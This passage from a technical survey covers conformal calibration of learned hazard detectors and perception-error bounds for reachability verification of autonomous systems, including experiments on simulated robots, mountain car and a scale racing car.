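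A cart that starts beyond 10 m reaches the critical region only after the detector wrongly outputs "safe", so the engineers have to place the cart there by hand to collect frames. The frames a cart takes after the detector's own errors may be harder to classify than the ones the engineers collect.

### Several hazards and several predicates

One image may contain several hazards, such as three pedestrians. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the detector becomes more cautious. Here the loss can be the share of pedestrians in a scene that the detector misses. Let λ measure caution, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration scene i. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

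(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new exchangeable scene is then at most α, provided that the most cautious setting misses nothing. To see why, suppose the engineers also had the labels for the new scene and chose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 scenes at or below α. Each of these scenes is equally likely to be the new one, so the new scene's expected loss would be at most α. The engineers don't have its labels, but the added 1 in the formula stands for the largest loss it could have, so the λ they actually choose is at least as cautious.

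With 199 scenes and α = 1%, the calibration losses may add up to at most 1, so the detector could miss half the pedestrians in each of two scenes. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the formula allows one missed calibration hazard, which again gives the 198th smallest score.

The share of hazards missed is a questionable loss for a safety proof, though. Missing one of ten pedestrians gives a loss of only 0.1, but the vehicle could hit that pedestrian. If the proof requires the detector to find every hazard, the loss should be 1 whenever it misses any.

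A safety argument can also depend on several predicates, each with its own detector. If detector i misses its hazard with probability at most αᵢ, then by the union bound the probability of at least one miss is at most α₁ + … + αₘ, however the errors depend on one another. If five detectors split a total of 1% equally, each is allowed 0.2% and needs at least 499 calibration hazards. These limits are stricter than necessary if the detectors tend to fail together, for example in fog. Engineers can instead record the largest score among the violated predicates in each hazardous scene and calibrate a single threshold on those scores, much as Lindemann and colleagues did with two measurement errors.

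### Coverage and calibrated probabilities

A classifier's output can be an unreliable probability even when its threshold has a 1% miss rate. Predicted probabilities are calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where the prediction is p. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) aims for calibrated predictions for vehicles that a neural network steers directly from camera images. Its predictor takes the last m images and estimates the probability that the vehicle will be safe k steps later.

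Coverage on hazards is the probability that the detector reports a hazard when there is one. Calibration concerns the probability of a hazard given the detector's output, and neither property implies the other. Suppose a detector gives 5,000 frames a 2% probability of being unsafe and another 5,000 frames a probability of zero. If there are 100 hazards, all in the first group, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a controller that moves whenever the probability is below 5% misses every hazard. Conversely, dividing every predicted probability by ten ruins the calibration but keeps the scores in the same order, so the conformal threshold shifts to match and the detector accepts the same frames.

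The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed share of safe outcomes, and averages the differences, weighted by bin size. The error is zero for the detector that led to 100 missed hazards. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (0 or 1), also penalises predictions that are calibrated but uninformative.

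Mao and colleagues add a conformal bound on the calibration error in each bin. They draw N examples from the bin with replacement, record the difference between the average prediction and the share of safe outcomes, and repeat this M times. The bound c is the k-th smallest difference, where k is (1 − α)(M + 1) rounded up. A prediction g then becomes the interval from g − c to g + c.

The paper notes that this guarantee is relative to the fixed, binned dataset. This is a serious limitation because redrawing the same examples adds no information about new ones. Suppose a bin contains 50 examples, all of them safe, with a prediction of 98% for each. Every redrawn sample is 100% safe, however large M is, so c is 2 percentage points and the interval runs from 96% to 100%. But at 95% confidence, 50 safe outcomes in a row are compatible with a true probability of only about 94%.

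The experiments used two simulated benchmarks and small physical racing cars. Calibrated probabilities were easier to predict over long horizons than safe or unsafe labels, presumably because the images often don't contain enough information to determine the outcome.

### A calibrated constraint in a latent space

A robot's planner can use a safety classifier's score to constrain the latent states that a world model predicts. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state z of 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task, and a small classifier maps z to a score c(z), which should be positive for safe states.

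Calibration uses held-out images that violate the constraint. Each image's nonconformity score is max(0, c(z)), which is zero if the classifier already puts the image on the unsafe side. The threshold η is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (1 − δ)(n + 1) rounded up, and the planner treats a latent state as safe only if c(z) ≥ η. If the classifier is right about enough of the calibration images, η is zero and the classifier is unchanged. Because η is never negative, calibration can make the classifier stricter but not more permissive.

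Because the world model's predictions are also imperfect, the planner surrounds its predicted path with a tube, a sequence of sets that should contain the actual latent states. A conformal bound on the one-step prediction error determines the tube's size. At each step k, the planned state must satisfy c(zₖ) ≥ η + τₖ, where τₖ approximates how far the score could fall within the tube.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three tasks, each with about 35 random starts and goals. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, another arm had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, and a pair of arms had to move a rope over an obstacle.

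| | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, no constraint | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |
| Safe runs, calibrated classifier without tube | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Safe runs, calibrated classifier with tube | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Safe runs that reached the goal, with tube | 100% | 94.3% | 88.6% |

The planner without a tube used the same classifier and threshold, so the comparison shows how much the tube contributed. On the cube task, the calibrated classifier alone kept fewer than a third of the runs safe. Its threshold accounts for the classifier's errors, but not for the world model's errors in predicting the latent state.

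The paper's theorem bounds only the probability that the latent states leave the tube. A bound on actual constraint violations would have to include the classifier's misses too, and the paper doesn't state the δ used for the classifier. For the tube, the error level was 10% on two of the tasks and 40% on the rope task. The theorem therefore guarantees at most 60% for the rope, far below the 100% observed. (Even 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%.)

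The calibration data are also questionable. The main text describes the data for the tube as held out, but according to the appendix they came from the same expert runs that trained the models, which could make the tube too narrow. The violating images for the classifier came from sampled robot positions rather than runs, so a planner that passes close to the constraint may meet more borderline cases than the calibration data contain, and these are harder to classify.

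### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent value

Calibration only moves a threshold, so it can't separate a safe state from an unsafe one that has the same latent value. A stricter error level can only turn acceptances into refusals. In the extreme case where safe and unsafe states have the same distribution of scores, a filter that accepts at most 12% of the unsafe states also accepts at most 12% of the safe ones.

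The rice experiment of Kim and colleagues came close to this extreme, because a colour camera can't show whether the opaque bottle is full. They recorded 50 spills and, for each, noted the highest spill probability the world model had predicted for the movement that caused it. From these values they set a threshold that should miss at most 12% of spills. The arm went ahead with a movement only if the predicted spill probability stayed below the threshold, and otherwise it stopped. They then tested each world model in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

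| | Colour camera | Camera and touch sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the spill probability | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Arm poured from a full bottle | 14% | 14% |
| Arm poured from an empty bottle | 18% | 60% |

The 14% is 7 spills in 50 trials, which is consistent with the 12% target, so calibration worked as intended for both models. But with the camera alone, the arm poured from empty bottles hardly more often than from full ones. A rule that ignored the bottle and allowed one movement in seven at random would have done about as well. Adding the touch sensor more than tripled the number of harmless movements at the same spill rate, because it provided information that could not be gained by changing the threshold.

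To find missing information before deployment, Kim and colleagues also propose estimating what share of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. For the overheating wax, colour images removed about 22% and infrared images about 80%. For the rice, colour images removed 96%, so this measure, like the classifier's accuracy, doesn't reveal a failure to predict spills.

Different training can solve part of the problem. Another wax model receives only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for the ordinary colour model, but it intervened at widely varying temperatures and, on average, earlier than the filter with infrared input. The model had presumably learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't determine the wax's temperature from a colour image.

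In a simulated version of the task, a filter failed because its images lacked information it needed. A vehicle on a hot plate looks burnt in colour images only after it has left the plate. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

### Measuring forced refusals

Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a latent representation forces a filter to refuse. They group logged actions into cells of similar actions from similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazardous action must refuse all of these safe actions, so its refusal rate on safe actions is at least the overlap.

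In their experiment, a planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. A block at a random place in the maze is visible only in the camera images. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They compared latent representations from three models: a world model trained without safety labels, a world model trained with the labels as an additional target, and a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. They trained the same kind of classifier on each representation and calibrated it on 598 hazards, one per episode, to accept at most 2% of hazards.

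| | World model | World model with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% target within sampling error, but two of them accepted more than 10% of the hazards that the block caused. The target is an average over all hazards. Most hazards evidently involved walls, and the ball's position and speed help to predict those. Calibrating on block hazards alone would lower their miss rate, but a filter whose representation lacks the block's position could achieve this only by refusing more actions wherever a block might be.

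Another test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. A stricter threshold would move pairs from the accepted group to the refused group. The filter on the separate encoder, which received the same images, was correct for both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

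The refusals also affected the planner's performance. It reached 72% of the reachable goals both without a filter and with the filter on the separate encoder, but only 39% with the filter on the ordinary world model and 32% with the filter on the model trained with labels. But with the separate encoder's filter, 6% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% with the other two filters and 37% without a filter.

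The overlap is most useful for comparing representations, because its value depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. Refusals also depend on the classifier. When the same classifier received the complete state from the simulator, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions. It refused fewer with the separate encoder, so missing information can't explain all the refusals. The experiment covers only one maze and one world model.

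Refusing an action is useful only if the alternative is safe, so the safety theorem of Mootz and colleagues assumes a backup policy, here braking, that keeps the system in a set of states from which it can still avoid failure. The ball can then leave that set only if the filter accepts a hazardous action, so the probability of leaving it in one step is at most 2%. This bound applies to random actions like those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues leave actions proposed by a planner to future work.

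### Warnings from human feedback

When only a person can judge what counts as unsafe, labelled hazards are scarce. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, have someone watch a robot's runs, possibly in simulation, and stop each run when it becomes unsafe. They record the state at which the person stops a run as an error state. In later runs, the robot raises an alert when its state is close enough to a recorded error state.

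Feldman and colleagues measure the distance from each of the N error states to its nearest neighbour among the others. They set the alert radius r to the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (1 − ε)(N + 1) rounded up. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, r is the 21st smallest distance. The same error states define the dangerous region and calibrate its size, which would normally invalidate the guarantee or require the slow calculations of full conformal prediction. But they prove that, for nearest-neighbour distances, a new error state lies within r of an old one with probability at least 1 − ε, without those calculations.

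The guarantee extends to a whole run. A run that becomes unsafe without any alert had no alert at its error state, which happens with probability at most ε. If a share β of all runs would become unsafe, the probability that a run becomes unsafe without an alert is at most εβ. In a simulation of a quadcopter with obstacles that its controller didn't take into account, 52% of runs ended in a collision, so for ε = 0.2 the bound is about 10%. None of the 50 test runs with the warning system ended in a collision.

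This theorem counts an alert at the error state itself as a success, even if it comes too late to prevent the accident. The observer therefore has to stop runs early, when a collision looks imminent, or mark a state several steps before the failure as the error state. The theorem does not bound false alarms. To reduce them, the method subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest error state, and the guarantee on misses still holds.

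### Propositions judged by multimodal models

A multimodal model, which accepts text and images, can judge a proposition such as "a person is in the doorway" without being trained on that proposition, and a system can use the answer as a safety predicate. If the model returns a confidence score, engineers can calibrate the model on labelled images like any other classifier. The hazardous error depends on the rule that uses the proposition. A wrong "no" is hazardous if the robot must stop when a person is in the doorway, whereas a wrong "yes" is hazardous if the robot may move only when the door is open. Each proposition needs its own hazardous examples, and engineers have to recalibrate whenever they reword the question, because new wording changes the detector.

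Error bounds are still far from standard for learned predicates. Nath and colleagues conclude that most existing methods for safety in latent spaces either filter actions without a formal guarantee, predict safety without controlling the robot, or only steer the robot back towards familiar situations. Within one study, Kim and colleagues used recorded spills to calibrate the threshold for the rice, but used a fixed threshold of 0.3 for the wax, with no stated limit on the miss rate.

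## Bounds for a whole run and their use in reachability analysis

To prove that the cart stays safe for 20 steps, engineers need a bound that holds for all 20 errors at once. They can get one by calibrating on whole runs.

### Frames and runs

The frames of one run aren't exchangeable. The cart is never farther from the wall than at the start, so swapping the first and last frames would usually give a sequence that it can't produce. The errors also influence one another through the controller. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) likewise notes that successive observations in forecasting usually depend on one another, so the standard conformal guarantee no longer holds.

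Pooling frames from several runs hides the problem. Suppose one run in ten takes place in fog, which causes 5 m errors throughout, and an engineer records five runs of 20 frames each. There is a 59% chance that none of the five is foggy. The engineer then has 100 small errors and a bound that seems well supported, but has sampled the weather only five times.

Whole runs can be exchangeable even though the frames within them aren't. The engineer draws each run's starting distance independently from the same distribution and keeps the detector and controller unchanged, and the weather follows the same distribution in every run. Each run is then an independent draw of a whole sequence, and the errors within it may depend on one another in any way. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this approach strong but restrictive, because it assumes many similar,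 independent runs.

Adaptive conformal inference needs only one run. It adjusts the error level after each hit or miss so that the share of misses approaches the target over time. But *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) notes that this guarantee is asymptotic and doesn't cover all steps at once. The long-run share of misses can be correct even if a cart hits the wall at step 4. The method also needs the true value after each step to count misses. That value eventually becomes available in forecasting, but usually not when a detector is in use.

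### A separate bound for each step

The simplest construction computes a conformal bound for each time step from the calibration runs' errors at that step. If a run has T steps and each bound fails with probability at most α/T, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α, by the union bound. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for state estimation.

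For 20 steps and α = 0.05, each step has an error level of 0.25%, so the engineers need at least 399 calibration runs.

How conservative the 20 bounds are depends on how errors at different steps are related. If each bound holds in 99.75% of runs and the errors are independent across steps, all 20 hold in 95.1% of runs, almost exactly the 95% target. If the same 0.25% of runs exceed the bound at every step, all 20 hold in 99.75% of runs, so the bounds are wider than a 95% guarantee requires.

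### The largest error in a run

The second construction scores each run by its largest error. All the errors of a run are at most q exactly when the largest one is, so the conformal theorem applies directly to whole runs. For α = 0.05, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound, however many steps each run has.

For the cart, the score is the largest overestimate, d̂ − d, in a run. If the engineers record 99 runs and the 95th smallest score is 2.6 m, then with probability at least 95%, no estimate in a new run is more than 2.6 m too high. When this bound holds, the 3 m contract holds at every step, and the cart stays at least 5 m from the wall for the whole run. As with single frames, the 95% is an average over calibration sets.

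The drawback is that every step gets the same bound. If one blurred frame late in each run causes a 2.6 m error, the verifier has to assume errors of up to 2.6 m from the start. In a comparison of methods for predicting a system's future states, *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds the largest-error bound especially conservative for this reason. Its own method calibrates a bound on the one-step error and widens it over time, using a limit on how much the system can amplify errors. This method suits predictions, which build on one another, better than it suits a detector that takes a new picture at every step.

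### Weights for the time steps

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, keep a single score per run but weight the steps. With eₜ for the size of the error at step t, the score is

s = max(w₁e₁, …, w_T e_T).

If C is the conformal bound on s, then with probability at least 1 − α every error satisfies eₜ ≤ C/wₜ. Suppose errors reach 0.5 m at the first of two steps and 2 m at the second. The unweighted score gives a bound of 2 m for both steps. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both weighted errors reach 0.4 m, so C = 0.4 m and the bounds are 0.5 m and 2 m.

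The method uses a first set of calibration runs to choose the weights that minimise the 95% quantile of s. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would make every score zero. Cleaveland and colleagues turn this optimisation problem into a linear complementarity program, which existing solvers handle efficiently, and prove that the conversion doesn't change the optimal value. They then calculate C from a second set of runs, because reusing the first would invalidate the guarantee.

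Minimising C doesn't quite suit verification, because C depends mostly on the smallest bounds. Let bₜ = C/wₜ be the bound at step t. The weights add up to 1, so C = 1/(1/b₁ + … + 1/b_T), which is the harmonic mean of the bounds divided by T. In the two-step example, bounds of 0.5 and 2 m give C = 0.4, while bounds of 0.4 and 4 m give about 0.36. If both pairs covered 95% of runs, minimising C would select the second pair, although it doubles the larger bound to reduce the smaller one by 10 cm.

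Cleaveland and colleagues tested the weights on two prediction tasks, with a 95% coverage target and 100 random splits of the data. In the first task, a network predicted the positions of simulated pedestrians at 20 steps over the next 2.5 seconds. Each split used 50 runs to set the weights, 596 to set the bound and 645 to test it. The weighted bounds covered 95.6% of the test runs, and the union bound covered 99.45%. For the second task, predicting the altitude of a simulated F16 jet over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%.

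The union bound's excess coverage for the pedestrians comes largely from dependence between steps, since large errors evidently tend to occur in the same runs. With that many calibration runs, each per-step bound is the largest calibration error at that step. If errors at different steps were independent, these bounds would cover about 97% of runs.

The weighted bounds were also smaller, especially for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to a few very large pedestrian errors, which affect the 99.75% quantile much more than the 95% quantile. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) has since used the weighted score instead of a union bound.

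### Bounds that vary with the state

Time weights work well for predictions because errors usually grow with the prediction horizon. A detector's errors often depend more on the system's state than on the time step. If one cart starts at 12 m and another at 40 m, their fifth frames look very different, but a single bound for step 5 has to cover both.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into M regions S₁, …, S_M, each with its own error bound ηᵢ. For a given region, the score of a run is its largest error while the system is in that region. With an error level of αᵢ, calibration on these scores gives

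P(at every step, if the state is in Sᵢ, the error is at most ηᵢ) ≥ 1 − αᵢ.

If the levels αᵢ add up to α, the union bound over regions implies that all the errors of a run stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α. The error budget is now split among regions instead of steps. For 90-step runs, a union bound over time needs at least 1,799 calibration runs. Seven regions with equal shares need 139, provided every run has a score for every region. (A run that never enters a region can't break its bound, so it can have a score of zero there.)

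For the 20-step cart and α = 0.05, the constructions compare as follows.

| Construction | Bound on the error | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over steps | Separate for each step | 399 |
| Largest error in a run | Same throughout | 19 |
| Time-weighted largest error | C/wₜ at step t | 19, plus runs for the weights |
| Seven regions, equal shares | ηᵢ in region i | 139, plus runs for the regions |

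Waite and colleagues gave every region the same share of the error budget, α/M. In a later paper, Geng and colleagues let the shares differ, which helps when a region has a few extreme errors. Suppose raising the error level from 1% to 2% lowers the bound from 4 m to 2 m in one region, but only from 0.30 m to 0.29 m in another. The first region should then get the larger share.

### Searching for the regions

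An algorithm has to choose the regions and their shares to keep the reachable sets small. Calculating reachable sets for every candidate would take far too long, so Geng and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of error bounds. Each recorded state contributes the error bound of its region, multiplied by the number of recorded states in that region and by γᵗ, where t is the time step and γ is slightly below 1. The first weight favours tight bounds in regions with many recorded states, and the second favours tight bounds early in a run, because early errors have more time to grow. Since the sum already includes a term for every recorded state, the number of states in a region counts twice.

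The regions are boxes formed by straight cuts through the state space. The loss changes abruptly when a cut moves a state from one box to another, so methods that follow a gradient don't work. Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, in which each candidate consists of cut positions and error levels:

1. It creates 1,000 candidates with random cuts and equal error levels.
2. It ranks them by the loss and keeps the better half.
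3. It creates 500 new candidates by combining cuts and error levels from pairs of survivors and changing some of them at random.
4. It rescales the error levels so that they add up to α again, and returns to step 2.

After 100 generations the algorithm has tried about 51,000 candidates, so some will have low bounds on the recorded runs by luck. The final bounds therefore have to come from runs that weren't used in the search. In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues used 500 runs for the search and 1,500 others for calibration. The guarantee holds even if the chosen regions are poor, because the algorithm fixes them before using the calibration runs.

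The same rule applies to later choices. An engineer who compares several partitions has to choose one using the search runs, before looking at the calibration runs.

Some boxes contain no recorded states. Geng and colleagues describe merging each of these with the neighbouring region that has the smallest bound, so that every state has a bound. The resulting bound is optimistic for states where nobody has measured an error, but real runs should rarely reach them.

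### From error bounds to reachable sets

The reachability analysis starts with the set of possible starting states and repeats four operations at each step:

1. It finds the regions that the current set touches.
2. For each of them, it widens the true value of the estimated quantity by ηᵢ on both sides, which gives all the estimates within the bound.
3. It calculates the commands that the controller can give for those estimates.
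4. It applies the dynamics to find all the possible next states.

A run can leave these sets only if an earlier error exceeded its bound, which happens with probability at most α.

Suppose a cart starts between 12 and 13 m from a wall, and its detector overestimates the distance by at most 2.6 m but may underestimate it by any amount. After one step, the cart may have moved to between 10 and 11 m, or an underestimate may have stopped it between 12 and 13 m. It may be between 8 and 9 m after two steps, and between 6 and 7 m after three. At 6 to 7 m, the estimate is at most 9.6 m, so the cart stops for good. With 95% probability, it stays at least 6 m from the wall for all 20 steps.

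The analysis has to keep track of which estimates are possible in each state. Suppose it records only that the cart is somewhere between 6 and 13 m and that the estimate is at most 15.6 m. If it applies the command "move forward" to the whole range, it gets positions down to 4 m and the proof fails. But a cart at 6 m can't receive that command, because that would require an overestimate of more than 4 m.

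For nonlinear systems, Waite, Geng and their colleagues preserve such connections with Taylor models in Verisig, a verification tool that some of them helped to develop. A Taylor model encloses a function's values within a polynomial plus an interval. The polynomial describes how the result depends on the starting state, and the interval contains the rest. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. With Taylor models, the polynomials cancel and give exactly zero. When the interval grows too large, Verisig converts it into a new polynomial part, a step called shrink-wrapping.

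### How the bounds accumulate

Even with perfect arithmetic, the reachable sets are larger than the range of states that most runs visit. A bound limits the size of each error but not the pattern of errors over time, so the analysis must allow for the worst error at every step. Suppose a vehicle moves sideways at each step by its perception error, which is at most 0.1 m. After 20 steps, the reachable set extends 2 m to each side. If the errors are independent and evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1 m, the standard deviation of the vehicle's position is only about 0.26 m.

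The 2 m limit has some justification, because glare could push every estimate the same way. But the analysis reduces each calibration run to its largest error, which discards evidence about how often this happens.

When error bounds depend on the state, a large reachable set is more likely to touch a region with a high bound, which makes the next set larger still. The loss therefore gives early steps more weight. When Waite and colleagues removed this weighting from the genetic search with seven regions, the widest reachable set grew from 0.115 to 0.145, and the average computing time rose from 5,249 to 9,601 seconds.

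### Branches and how to merge them

When a reachable set crosses the boundary between two regions, each part has a different error bound and the analysis has to follow both parts. The sets also split when the estimates allow different commands, as they did for the cart. If every branch split in two at each step, there would be over a million branches after 20 steps.

Many of these branches overlap. Waite and colleagues delete a branch when it lies entirely inside another. It is difficult to test whether one Taylor model contains another, so they run the test when shrink-wrapping has turned the outer set into a box. With seven regions, this cut the average time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the sets. Shrink-wrapping branches early to allow more deletions reduced the time to 3,096 seconds, but the width of the widest set grew from 0.115 to 0.154.

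Geng and colleagues also merge branches that are similar but not identical. If there are more than B branches, their algorithm groups them into B clusters by the distance between their midpoints. It replaces each cluster with the average of its Taylor models and widens the interval of that average until it contains every model in the cluster. The sets remain valid, but they may include states that no branch contained.

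In the cart example, the branches after one step cover 10 to 11 m and 12 to 13 m, and merging them adds the gap between 11 and 12 m. If the verifier merges at every step, the set eventually extends down to 5.4 m instead of 6 m, because it includes carts just beyond 7.4 m that could still move. The proof still succeeds, but the margin above 5 m shrinks from 1 m to 0.4 m.

### Mountain car

Both papers report tests of the method on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to drive up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. The position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 in the simulator's units. A neural network estimates the position from a greyscale image, and a second network controls the engine. The controller receives the true velocity, so only the position estimate is uncertain.

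The researchers recorded 4,000 runs from starting positions between −0.55 and −0.45 and analysed 90 steps with a 95% target. They blurred the images, although the detector had trained on images without blur. The blur was a distribution shift for the detector but not for the conformal bound, because the calibration and test runs had the same blur. The researchers used half the runs for testing. For the regions, they used 500 of the remaining runs to guide the search and 1,500 to set the bounds. For the baseline, they used the time weights of Cleaveland and colleagues, choosing the weights with 50 to 200 of the remaining runs and setting the bounds with the rest.

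In the paper by Waite and colleagues, a single error bound for the whole state space, equivalent to the largest-error score, gave a reachable set up to 0.939 wide, more than half the track. The maximum width fell to 0.225 with time weights, 0.203 with three optimised regions and 0.115 with seven. The position of the boundaries between regions also mattered, as five regions of equal size gave a maximum of 0.520, compared with 0.230 for four.

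The table shows some of Geng and colleagues' later results. Total width is the sum of the set's widths over all steps, and coverage is the share of 2,000 test runs whose errors all stayed within their bounds.

| | Total width | Largest width | Computing time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions, optimised shares | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96.4 h | 95.2% |
| 4 regions, optimised shares | 5.254 | 0.166 | 110.6 h | 95.2% |
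| 7 regions, optimised shares | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 h | 94.8% |
| 7 regions, equal shares | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 h | 95.2% |
| Time weights from 100 runs | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49.1 h | 95.3% |
| Time weights from 200 runs | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 h | 94.2% |

Seven regions with equal shares reduced the total width by 21% compared with the best time-based result, but took about five times as long. The advantage of four regions is less certain. The baseline's total width didn't fall steadily with more runs (it was 5.698 with 50 and 6.611 with 100), so it probably depends on which runs the researchers happened to draw. Optimising the shares made little difference.

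All the coverage figures are within sampling error of 95%. This is slightly surprising for the regions, because a union bound usually gives more coverage than necessary. Here, large errors in different regions evidently occurred in different runs, so the union bound added little extra coverage.

The guarantee for the reachable sets in the table is only 75%, however, because Waite and colleagues calculated those sets only for starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of the range from which they drew the runs. The error bounds fail in at most 5% of all runs, but those failures could all come from this fifth, where the failure rate would then be 25%. Waite and colleagues also plotted sets for the full range, and the seven-region sets were smaller than the time-based ones at every step.

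The table in Geng and colleagues' paper probably has the same limitation. For equal shares, its largest widths match the earlier ones to three decimal places. The paper also describes splitting the starting range into 200 intervals of width 0.0001, which together cover only 0.02.

### A small racing car

The second experiment of Geng and colleagues is closer to a real robot. A one-tenth-scale racing car has to take a corner between walls. A neural network reads 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner and estimates the car's heading and distance relative to a reference path. A particle filter then combines the estimates over time, which makes successive errors depend on one another, but run-level scores can still be used. The controller always steers 15° left or 15° right, its full range, so the analysis has to branch whenever the sign of the estimated deviation is uncertain.

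The researchers generated 4,000 runs of 50 steps, or 5 seconds, from a starting area of 0.2 × 1 m. They used 1,000 runs to search for regions, 1,000 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The cuts divided the car's two position coordinates, because most large errors occurred near the corner. At most 300 branches remained after each step.

| | Total area | Smallest distance to a wall | Computing time | Coverage |
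|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions, optimised shares | 2.596 m² | 16.55 cm | 225.7 h | 97.1% |
| 8 regions, optimised shares | 2.469 m² | 21.12 cm | 211.0 h | 97.4% |
| 9 regions, optimised shares | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 h | 97.5% |
| Time weights from 200 runs | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 195.5 h | 94.6% |
| Time weights from 300 runs | 2.479 m² | 19.99 cm | 198.0 h | 94.7% |

The gain over time weights is much smaller than for the mountain car. Using nine regions reduced the total area by 0.5% and increased the proven distance to the wall by about 1 cm. All the cars in the recorded runs start in nearly the same place and take the same corner, so they presumably reach the difficult area at about the same time, which makes time a good substitute for position. The extra coverage suggests that the union bound over regions was looser here. Geng and colleagues propose replacing it with optimised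 weights for the regions.

The branch limit had a larger effect than the choice of bound. With nine regions and a limit of 25 branches, the analysis took 49.3 hours, but the area grew to 3.885 m² and the proven distance to the wall fell to 8.99 cm. With a limit of 100, the analysis took 109.4 hours and the distance was 20.95 cm. Raising the limit to 500 increased the time to 335.8 hours without improving the distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before most of the branches form.

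### What the 95% refers to

The probability is taken over the draw of the calibration runs and over the starting state and errors of one new run. Lindemann and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over runs, not for each individual run. The 95% guarantee can hold even if the cart's detector always fails from one starting distance, as long as few runs start there.

The guarantee also applies to each run of a fixed length, so a cart that makes 100 runs a day could exceed its error bounds in about five of them, though an excessive error doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Lowering the error level to 0.1% per run would require at least 999 calibration runs for the largest-error score, 6,999 for seven regions that split the error level equally, and 19,999 for a union bound over 20 steps.

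The new run must also use the same controller as the calibration runs. If the engineers change the controller because the reachable sets came too close to the wall, they need new calibration runs, because the system will visit different states. A similar problem arises when a planner compares many plans. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates the largest prediction error of a latent world model over a whole run, and notes that the guarantee doesn't hold simultaneously for all the plans the planner examines. A planner that picks the safest-looking of 1,000 plans may favour those whose risks the model underestimates.

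Given these conditions, engineers may not need to calculate reachable sets at all, because the calibration runs already show how the real system behaves with the real controller. If all 59 of 59 runs were safe, this would establish with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs are safe. Engineers could also calibrate sets directly on the recorded states, without a model of the dynamics. Waite and colleagues expect such statistical sets to be too large, but the experiments in both papers don't test this, since they only compare different error bounds within the same reachability analysis.

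The better argument for reachability analysis is that it separates the statistical claim from the proof. If the model of the dynamics is right, every run that starts in the analysed range and whose errors stay within the bounds also stays within the reachable sets, even if its pattern of errors has never been recorded. This guarantee still holds if some starting positions in that range become more or less frequent, and only the probability that the errors stay within their bounds has to be measured again.

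## Probabilistic detector models and model checking

Reachability analysis allows for every pattern of errors within the bounds, including patterns that almost never occur. A probabilistic detector model instead assigns a probability to each possible estimate, given the true state. Engineers can then calculate how likely a violation is, whereas a perception contract only separates tolerable estimates from intolerable ones. This calculation requires an assumption about how errors at different steps are related.

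### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix counts how often a detector gives each answer for each true state. Engineers divide the true and estimated values into a few classes, run the detector on labelled images and count the results. The probability of the estimate ŝ in state s is then

P(ŝ | s) = (images of s for which the detector returns ŝ) / (all images of s).

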